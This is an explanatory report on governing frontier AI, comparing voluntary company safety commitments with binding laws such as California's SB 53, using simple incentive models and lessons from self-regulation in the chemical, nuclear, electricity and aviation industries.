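# Binding Regulation or Voluntary Commitments for AI, with the Case for Cross-Sector Collaboration and Real-Time Risk Monitoring

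## What counts as a voluntary commitment, and what makes a rule binding?

The governance of frontier AI consists of the rules, promises and institutions that shape how companies build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of it began as promises. In July 2023 seven companies gave the US government a list of voluntary safety commitments, and AI companies have signed several more since. Binding laws came later and in fewer places. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Policymakers disagree about whether voluntary commitments can replace laws.

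### Models, safeguards and risks

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) describes models that reason through complex problems, write software and power AI agents, which are systems that use digital tools on their own.

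Frontier AI has no natural boundary, so each pledge or law has to define which models it covers. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the 2023 commitments about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on release, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Existing products were therefore excluded. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic), including those used in later fine-tuning. A comparison with other models keeps up with the technology, but people can dispute which model is more powerful. Developers can count operations, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated, so SB 53 requires a state department to review the definition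 every year.

Many frontier developers have a safety framework, a written policy that names dangerous capabilities, the thresholds at which they matter, and the safeguards required once a model reaches those thresholds. These commitments are usually conditional. For example, a company might commit to adding specified safeguards before releasing a model if tests show it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

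A developer's own use of a model, called internal deployment, can do harm even before the model is released. A rule that applies only on release does not cover that earlier period. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the company, but a separate provision requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

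In an independent audit, an outside body examines whether a developer's controls exist and work as claimed. This differs from an evaluation, which tests the model. If a company promises to test whether its model can write malicious software, that test is an evaluation, and an auditor would check whether the company ran it and whether anyone acted on the result.

As for the risks themselves, Bengio and colleagues sort them into three groups:

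- **Misuse**: people use AI to cause harm on purpose, for instance through fraud, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunction**: a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. The failures run from unreliable answers to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.
- **Effects on society as a whole**: examples are disruption of the labour market and a decline in people's capacity to form and act on their own beliefs.

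SB 53 is mainly about misuse and malfunction. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. A gradual loss of jobs, however large, could not meet that definition.

### From promise to law

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that is not in itself legally enforceable. The standard example is the pledge that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made in 2023, which was announced on 21 July (Crowell & Moring, *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way*, 2023).

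The words "as such" leave room for an indirect legal effect. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive claims even where no law specifically covers AI. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites FTC actions over unsubstantiated AI claims, including cases against DoNotPay and Air AI. A developer that advertised a safety practice it did not follow might face a similar case. Because such a case would depend on people being misled, a developer that openly abandoned the practice would be much harder to pursue this way.

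Soft law is a wider category that includes standards, codes and frameworks that guide conduct without direct legal force. Governments write a good deal of it. Examples include the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and Executive Order 14409, which the Trump administration issued in June 2026. The order invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models for federal assessment up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access, and it rules out mandatory licensing. Companies can decline to take part even though the president signed the order, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* treats it as a textbook case of soft law.

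Soft law can be quick to draft, and the organisations expected to follow it often help write it, which gives them less reason to oppose it. It can also gain legal weight over time. BBB National Programs observes that regulators and courts often consult voluntary standards when they judge whether a company behaved reasonably.

Under self-regulation, a company or its industry writes, checks and enforces the rules. A company may police itself, or an industry may set up a body that examines its members against a common standard. BBB National Programs, which runs such industry bodies and so has a stake in the matter, argues that people should not confuse either arrangement with the kind of voluntary review in the executive order. Review lets government and industry exchange information about a model, but accountability usually also requires standards, independent evaluation and some way to compare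 a company's conduct with its stated commitments. The distinction is useful whatever the source's interest, because a developer could submit every model for review and still not be held accountable for what it did afterward.

Under co-regulation, industry writes or applies the detailed rules and a public authority approves, supervises and enforces them. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce with penalties, orders or damages.

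These categories can overlap, as they do in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies it as the first US law on frontier AI safety. The law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and then comply with it. The duty to comply is binding, but the developer writes the framework. This is close to co-regulation, except that no authority has to approve the framework first.

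### Five questions to ask of any scheme

Five questions help show where a scheme falls between voluntary and binding better than its label alone: who writes the rule, whom it covers, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and who can change the rule or leave the scheme.

The table applies them to SB 53 and to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Joint Commitment is also called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", after Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its terms at length.

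| Question | Joint Commitment (a promise) | SB 53 (a statute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the rule? | The signatories agree a short text; each company designs its own controls | The state legislature sets the duties; each large developer writes its own safety framework |
| Whom does it cover? | The six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
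| Who checks? | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board | A state emergency office receives incident reports and risk summaries; the Attorney General can sue |
| What follows a breach? | No legal penalty | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| Who can change or leave it? | The companies, which plan to meet regularly to update standards; any of them can leave | The legislature can amend it and federal law can override it; a developer can revise its own framework but cannot opt out of the law |

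Voluntary commitments and binding rules differ most plainly in coverage. A voluntary commitment covers only the companies that choose to make it. Amazon and Microsoft signed commitments in 2023 but are not among the six companies that signed in 2026. SB 53 applies to any developer above the threshold, whether or not the developer agrees.

Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding", which in the vocabulary used here means voluntary. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is small, equal to 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue per violation for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The duty is still binding, because a court can find that the company broke the law and order it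 to pay.

The law in the last row holds a developer to whatever its framework currently provides, but the developer can make the framework less demanding without permission. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A voluntary commitment can require more than a statute, even if nobody can enforce it. Under the Joint Commitment, each company brings in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls work. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but not to hire one. A California Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed.

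### Two disputes that people often confuse

Debates about AI policy tend to merge the question of whether AI needs safeguards with the question of who should set and enforce them. Reactions to the Joint Commitment show why it helps to keep the two apart. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the document as in many ways a positive step and as a path towards a standard of self-regulation. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued in remarks quoted by Duball that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Neither treats safeguards as unnecessary, but they disagree about whether companies can be left in charge of them.

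Trump's case for leaving companies in charge was partly practical. He told reporters that frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into, and he praised the "self-policing" that developers had already done. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the White House meeting as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". This argument is about who has the knowledge to supervise a model, so it could be right or wrong regardless of how serious the risks are.

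People who accept voluntary commitments also disagree about how long the commitments should last. The companies that signed in 2023 intended their promises to stand until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House at the time described the promises as only a first step towards binding obligations. In the more tentative 2026 text, codifying the steps in law "may make sense" over time, and Duball notes that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. The Federation of American Scientists warns against treating soft law as a permanent solution, which it was never meant to be.

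### Turning points, July 2023 to December 2026

- **21 July 2023**: Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration.
- **May 2024**: AI companies promise at an international summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- **29 September 2025**: California enacts SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- **June 2026**: Executive Order 14409 creates a voluntary federal review of unreleased frontier models.
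- **2 August 2026**: The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act begin, on the timetable in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).
- **29 September 2026**: Trump and six companies sign the Joint Commitment, after a July security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.
- **November 2026**: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral sign French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which a French safety group says lacks teeth, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.
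- **4 December 2026**: The Dumfries House Principles appear, with no aim of prescribing a regulatory system, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

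## Why would a company keep a safety promise that nobody can enforce?

A developer may promise a safety test in good faith and later find that the test would delay an important release. If no court or regulator can compel the developer to run it, the decision depends on what the company would lose by breaking the promise and on how much its leaders care about safety for its own sake. Economists have long studied similar choices about pollution and product safety, and researchers have since applied their methods to AI.

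### Why the market may reward too little care

Companies have commercial reasons to sell safe products. Customers who can judge safety pay less for a dangerous product, and accidents damage a company's reputation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that AI companies have these incentives too, but in a form that appears weaker than in other industries. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

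Much of the harm from AI can fall on people who never bought it. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer while the developer keeps its subscription revenue. Economists call such harm a negative externality. A precaution against it can benefit society by much more than it costs and still lose the developer money.

A company gives up more by taking the precaution when it has competitors. Testing takes staff, computing power and time, and delay does the most harm when the first company to release a product gains customers, data and talent that latecomers cannot easily win back. A company that cuts its testing gets ahead of its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may matter less than this account assumes, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research. That would weaken the pressure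 to hurry.

Competition can also increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others build products on it. Competition generally led the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The language model's provider could still invest too little, because it did not receive the full value its safety work created for everyone else. Frontier developers are in the provider's position when they sell access to their models.

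Outsiders also know much less than the developer. Customers cannot inspect a complex model, and according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. A customer who cannot tell whether a company ran a promised test cannot reward the company for running it. Developers can misjudge their own models too, because neural networks are hard to interpret, and an overconfident company may skip a precaution without believing it has put anyone at risk.

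### A game with two firms

A simple game shows how these pressures work together. Two firms are about to release models, and each can take a costly precaution or skip it. The numbers are invented and represent profit.

| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm takes the precaution** | Firm 100, rival 100 | Firm 70, rival 120 |
| **Firm skips it** | Firm 120, rival 70 | Firm 90, rival 90 |

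Each firm that skips the precaution also causes 60 of harm to the public, which appears in neither firm's accounts.

If its rival takes the precaution, a firm earns 120 by skipping it and 100 by taking it. If its rival skips, the firm earns 90 by skipping and 70 by taking it. Skipping pays 20 more in both cases, so two firms that care only about profit will both skip. Each then earns 90, although each would have earned 100 if both had taken the precaution. Their combined earnings, minus the harm to the public, fall from 200 to 60.

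Askell and colleagues note that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, but trust would not help in a single round of this game. Even a firm certain that its rival will be careful gains 20 by skipping, so the payoffs have to change.

A penalty can do that. Suppose a firm faces a fine of 50 for skipping the precaution and a one-in-two chance that the authorities catch it. The expected penalty is 25, so skipping is now worth 95 against a careful rival and 65 against a careless one, while taking the precaution is worth 100 and 70. Any expected penalty above 20 has the same effect. Both firms are also better off than they were without the fine, because each can now count on the other to be careful.

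The general condition is that a firm complies when

C ≤ p × F + L

where C is the cost of complying, including lost sales, p is the chance of detection, F is the fine, and L is the firm's expected other losses, such as departing customers. The reasoning follows Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, who treated the chance of catching an offender and the size of the punishment as choices for public policy. A government can raise either one. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, a fine of 50 gives an expected penalty of only 15, and the firm complies only if it also expects to lose at least 5 in other ways.

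A fine can be large enough to change a firm's behaviour and still be much smaller than the harm. If a firm has a 50% chance of being caught, the fine must be 120 for the expected penalty to equal the 60 of harm it causes. Fines are also limited by what a company can pay. Askell and colleagues observe that companies may therefore give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation looks weak by this test. A developer just large enough to face it earns revenue of almost $10 million a week, so even a short delay could cost more than the fine for one violation. If so, the law's effect on that developer depends mostly on L.

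### How large could the temptation be?

Nobody has measured C for a frontier developer that is considering a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers an illustrative model in which several companies share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for one commercial prize. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. In the main version of the model, slower development reduces the danger because safety research has more time to build up.

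Gan works out how much safety an extra month must buy before a company will accept the delay. The measure is cumulative hazard, the running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe. For a racing company the threshold is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profit, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With three companies, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule that slowed all three equally, it would be only 0.25 per cent, because no company would lose ground to another. Of the 8.3 points, 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

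These figures don't estimate how real companies behave, because Gan set κ to reproduce an assumed racing speed and took several other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's more relevant result is that a voluntary pledge to slow down together would not hold, since each company would gain by speeding up again.

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 does not limit speed. Gan accepts that the commitment's audits could reduce risk by increasing safety work, but in Gan's model, companies use part of any added safety to race faster. When Gan raised every company's safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to about 54 per cent. A common rule on speed reduced it to about 6 per cent without any extra safety spending.

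### What can hold a promise in place without a fine

Companies deal with each other more than once. Suppose the two firms play the game repeatedly, and each stops taking the precaution for good as soon as the other skips it. A firm that skips it then earns 20 more in that round but 10 less in every later round, 90 instead of 100. If they value future profit as much as present profit, both firms keep the promise as long as they expect an average of at least two more rounds.

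This works only if each firm can see what the other did and expects to gain enough from future cooperation. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round, weakening the incentive to cooperate even if no company had a large lead.

An experiment gives some support to the idea that people match each other's behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose between Safe and Unsafe development over at least five rounds. Unsafe choices moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and they also tended to choose it more often when they were behind.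 One company's breach could therefore lead others to break their promises.

Those patterns came from exploratory analysis. The experiment did not support its preregistered prediction that people would play more safely under a maximum risk of 90 per cent than under one of 60 per cent. This result fits poorly with the deterrence condition, which implies that a higher expected loss should lead to more care. Companies with lawyers and accountants may calculate more closely than individual volunteers do, but the experiment cannot show this.

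A promise is also harder to keep when a rival never made it. In the game, a careful firm earns 70 while its careless rival earns 120. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) similarly argues that voluntary codes are only as good as their weakest link.

Competitors could agree to punish those who break their word. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which companies can choose whether to pledge safe conduct, and peers or an institution penalise only those who pledge and then cheat. In a short race, this was socially beneficial in every scenario modelled, whereas penalising all risk-taking sometimes did harm. The pledges in the model are binding once made, so the result does not support promises without enforcement. AI has no obvious body to impose the penalties. Most major frontier developers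 belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but according to Lawfare the group has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

A company may keep a safety promise to protect its reputation with customers and staff. Customers may leave a company that breaks its word, and so may employees, who are better placed to notice. In 2018, after staff protested against a military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Google took on a $1.2 billion contract with Israel in 2021 and dismissed employees who protested against it, then dropped the commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. The staff obtained the promise but could not make Google keep it. AI companies can still revise their public promises, as Anthropic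 did when it changed its safety policy in 2026.

Some companies do hold back when no law requires it. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model over cybersecurity risks, which shows that profit alone doesn't fully explain how companies behave. Tech Policy Press treats the decision as evidence of how far the public depends on the discretion of a few executives. That reading is also fair, since the decision gives no assurance that the next executive will show the same restraint or that the next model will be handled the same way.

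An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to demand precautions and to charge careless clients more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, records a proposal that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and police each other through it. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want to inspect their work. Insurance is least useful for the largest risks, since a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could cover.

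### Volunteering to head off a law

Companies may also restrain themselves to avoid stricter regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this behaviour in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, citizens can campaign for regulation, but organising a campaign is costly. If companies voluntarily do enough, citizens have less to gain from a law and may decide not to campaign.

Maxwell and colleagues also looked at US data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases where membership grew. The threat alone seems to have changed their behavior, which is good evidence for self-regulation under pressure. However, US law already required many factories to report their toxic releases, so outsiders could see whether a factory had improved. Outsiders often cannot check an AI developer's internal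 testing in the same way.

The public can gain by accepting a voluntary safeguard that is weaker than a law. Suppose that a law would be worth 50 to the public and that campaigning for it would cost 20, for a net gain of 30. If companies offer a voluntary safeguard worth 35, the public does better by accepting it. The companies also gain if the safeguard costs them less than the law would.

The public loses if the safeguard is worth less than 30. That could happen because outsiders overestimated it from the start, or because companies let it lapse after the campaign ended and political interest faded. Restarting the campaign would take another 20. A promise made to prevent a law is therefore safest when outsiders can check it and legislators can return to the subject quickly.

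Companies make weak promises when the threat of regulation is weak. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines schemes in which a government offers publicity and modest technical help to companies that meet environmental goals. Earlier work had treated such schemes as a cheap and superior way to pre-empt regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out a tax. Trump's opposition to federal AI legislation puts the Joint Commitment closer to this case, although state laws still put some pressure on companies.

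Companies may have other motives for volunteering, and Innes and Sam (2008) list several from research on pollution. A company may want to avoid boycotts, future liability or frequent inspections. It may also hope to encourage stricter standards that would burden its rivals more than itself. A promise made for that last reason could lead to more laws, which might serve the company better than the public.

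### How a promise can acquire legal force

**Deceptive statements.** Four days after the July 2023 commitments, a law firm's article, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the FTC could enforce them through its power over misleading claims. The agency had already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes and advertising principles. It judges a statement by the overall impression it gives a reasonable consumer, so careful drafting does not always protect a company. State authorities have almost identical powers.

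The FTC has since applied the same approach to AI. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency told companies that sell access to models to honour any promise they give customers, in whatever form or place they give it. The FTC (2025) also says it required companies to substantiate claims about AI safety. Enforcement continued under new leadership. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reported that Workado agreed in April 2025 to settle allegations that it had made false or misleading claims about its tool for detecting AI-written text.

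These powers fit some safety promises better than others. Sayyed (2026) groups Workado with cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision and Evolv as actions over AI performance and efficacy, which matter directly to a buyer. A claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's decision. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot for help with spreadsheets may never have heard of the developer's promise to test for biological weapons risk. Vague wording is another obstacle. A pledge to carry out external testing is specific enough for the FTC to check, but much of the 2023 text commits companies to "developing" or "prioritizing" something.

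The agency's priorities also change. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems' behaviour against consumers' expectations. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) notes that the statement is not final. Holland & Knight (2026) describe its focus as whether companies mislead consumers about what their systems are designed to do. A broken promise about catastrophic risk is only loosely related to that focus. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, doubts that the major providers have made statements that would support a case under the proposal.

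Deception law can also discourage companies from making specific safety promises. A company that promises a particular test and then omits it could face a deception case that it would have avoided by promising nothing. Lawyers therefore have good reason to recommend vague commitments.

People harmed by AI may be able to sue the developer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Wildeford, drawing on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, explains that voluntary commitments can affect such a case because courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding what care was reasonable. If most developers test for a known danger because they promised to, a developer that does not may look negligent. The practice has to be common, but it need not be universal, so a promise by some companies can raise the standard for a company that never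 signed. Brookings gives the example of medicine, where courts use the profession's own standards to judge a doctor's conduct.

If competition leads every developer to drop a test, a claimant can no longer point to common practice as evidence that skipping it was careless. American courts can still find a whole industry careless, but the claimant has to persuade a judge or jury without that evidence.

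Negligence claims also need an injured person who can trace the harm to the developer's carelessness. That is plausible if an AI system releases a destructive computer worm, a scenario van der Merwe and colleagues consider, but much harder for diffuse harms such as a general loss of trust in online information. Such claims come after the damage, as the lawsuit against OpenAI did after the July 2026 incident. The prospect of paying damages can make a company careful beforehand, but the effect weakens as the possible harm grows beyond what the company could pay.

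## How has self-regulation worked in other dangerous industries?

Other industries faced these incentives long before AI developers did, and self-regulation had widely different results among them. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and electricity companies in the United States each set up a body to police its members after a disaster damaged trust in the whole industry. Aircraft makers worked under binding rules, but the government let them do some of the checking themselves.

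### Chemicals: a code without an outside check

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also hurt the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it, and over the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Nash, who compared several environmental codes of this kind, observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that people distrust or think unsafe.

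*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but didn't require any particular cut in pollution. Each company set its own target and graded its own progress every year. It could meet the duty to reduce waste by using less office paper. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the weak enforcement, because it limits how far competitors can punish one another.

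King and Lenox could test the programme because US factories have to report their toxic releases to the government. They followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

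Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In one statistical model they improved more slowly, but in a second, which in effect compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. Meanwhile, toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the programme had not caused.

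King and Lenox's explanation is that companies with poor records had much to gain from a respectable label, and nobody checked them once they had it. They acknowledge that members may only have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully than other firms. The study also covers routine releases, not accidents or worker injuries, where the programme may have done better.

The association later added outside checks. An industry statement in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Basta, writing in the trade press, describes mandatory compliance and auditing. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research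 with a direct role in the reform. Their data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether certification reduced members' pollution.

A frontier developer's safety framework resembles the early version of Responsible Care, since the developer chooses its own thresholds and usually judges for itself whether it has met them. But the effects of self-regulation are harder to measure in AI. Chemical plants released pollution every day and had to report it by law, whereas the worst AI harms would be rare and no public register shows how carefully each developer tests. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

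### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, calls this an unusual step in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The utilities oversee the institute but gave it enough authority to pressure any one of them.

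The institute sends teams into each plant, including staff from other utilities who can recognize a badly run control room, and gives the plant a numerical grade. James Ellis, who used to run the institute, lists these grades among the reasons the institute works, along with confidentiality, pressure from other chief executives and the effect on insurance rates. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that the institute's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

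Membership is voluntary, but leaving would be expensive. Insurers refer to the institute's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, argues that a plant outside the institute would be nearly impossible to insure. Devanney adds that US liability law in effect makes plant operators insure one another, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

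The institute also has the backing of a regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox note that the institute had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect for itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. In 1991 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on the institute's evaluations instead of doing its own inspections. It did find cases in which the NRC had not issued a safety notice because the institute had already warned the industry.

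World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that a typical US reactor's output rose from about 63 per cent of its maximum in the 1980s to about 91 per cent later, while automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from around seven a year to none. It is hard to say how much of this improvement the institute caused, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and operators were also gaining experience under a federal regulator. However, Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled the institute's effect and found fewer unplanned shutdowns.

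Utilities also recovered an unusually large share of what they spent on safety. An executive at the institute told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a plant that runs safely also sells more electricity. In the compliance condition C ≤ p × F + L, this revenue offset part of C. An AI developer may gain customers from a more reliable model, but a month spent testing for biological weapons risk brings in no comparable income. Utilities also lost little by sharing what they learned, because regulation limited competition between them.

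The institute is having trouble recruiting newcomers. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined the institute's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit to a framework built around large plants. The NRC also plans to cut back its own inspections, which Nieh has justified partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed under a regulator's supervision, and it may not survive both a weaker regulator and a group of companies that stay outside the institute.

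Other industries have thought about copying the model. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

### The electricity grid: voluntary standards until the lights went out

A blackout across the northeastern United States in 1965 led the electricity industry to create a reliability council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), in 1968. The council wrote standards for operating the grid but had no power to enforce them. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the council relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and the companies' mutual self-interest.

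If those motives work anywhere, they should work on a power grid, because the companies' lines are connected and one operator's mistake can cut off its neighbours within minutes. On 14 August 2003, a failure that spread this way cut power to an area with about 50 million people. Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States run from $4 billion to $10 billion.

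The failure began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost three of its main high-voltage lines because it had let trees grow too close to them. Its monitoring system had also broken down without an adequate backup, so its operators didn't understand how bad the situation was. NERC investigators identified seven violations of the standards, four by FirstEnergy and three involving the regional coordinators that were supposed to watch over the grid and warn others.

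The Task Force traced these failures partly to how the industry set and enforced its standards. Companies voted on the rules they would have to follow. Some rules were vague or missing, and none defined what a utility had to do about trees. Audits were irregular, and a company that did badly in one did not have to fix the problem. The Task Force concluded that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout". That caution is reasonable, because some companies might not have complied with mandatory standards either.

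This weakness was already known. Competition had been breaking up the old utilities and changing the incentives that once held the voluntary system together, and a 1998 report to the US energy secretary had discussed the problem. NERC itself wanted enforceable rules, but Congress did not pass them until July 2005, almost two years after the blackout.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) describes the new system. An industry-run organisation, NERC, still drafts the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. NERC was the only applicant for the role. It must show FERC that it is performing well after three years and then every five, and FERC can begin proceedings to remove it if it fails to do so. Companies that break the standards now face penalties,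 as Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* explains. This is co-regulation in the sense used here, and CEPA, a policy research centre, has published a proposal to copy it for AI.

The 2003 blackout is strong evidence against relying on peer pressure alone. It is weaker evidence for the system that followed, because the 2006 report covers the new law but came too early to show its effect on blackouts. Grid standards were also built around a clear engineering test. Operators had to keep the system able to survive the loss of any single component, and to restore that ability within 30 minutes of a failure. No comparable test exists for whether a frontier AI model is safe to release.

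### Aircraft: a failure inside a binding system

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. In 2005 it reorganised this practice, giving manufacturers more authority.

The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process and received its certificate in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control program called MCAS that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It acted on a reading from a single sensor, and in both crashes the reading was wrong.

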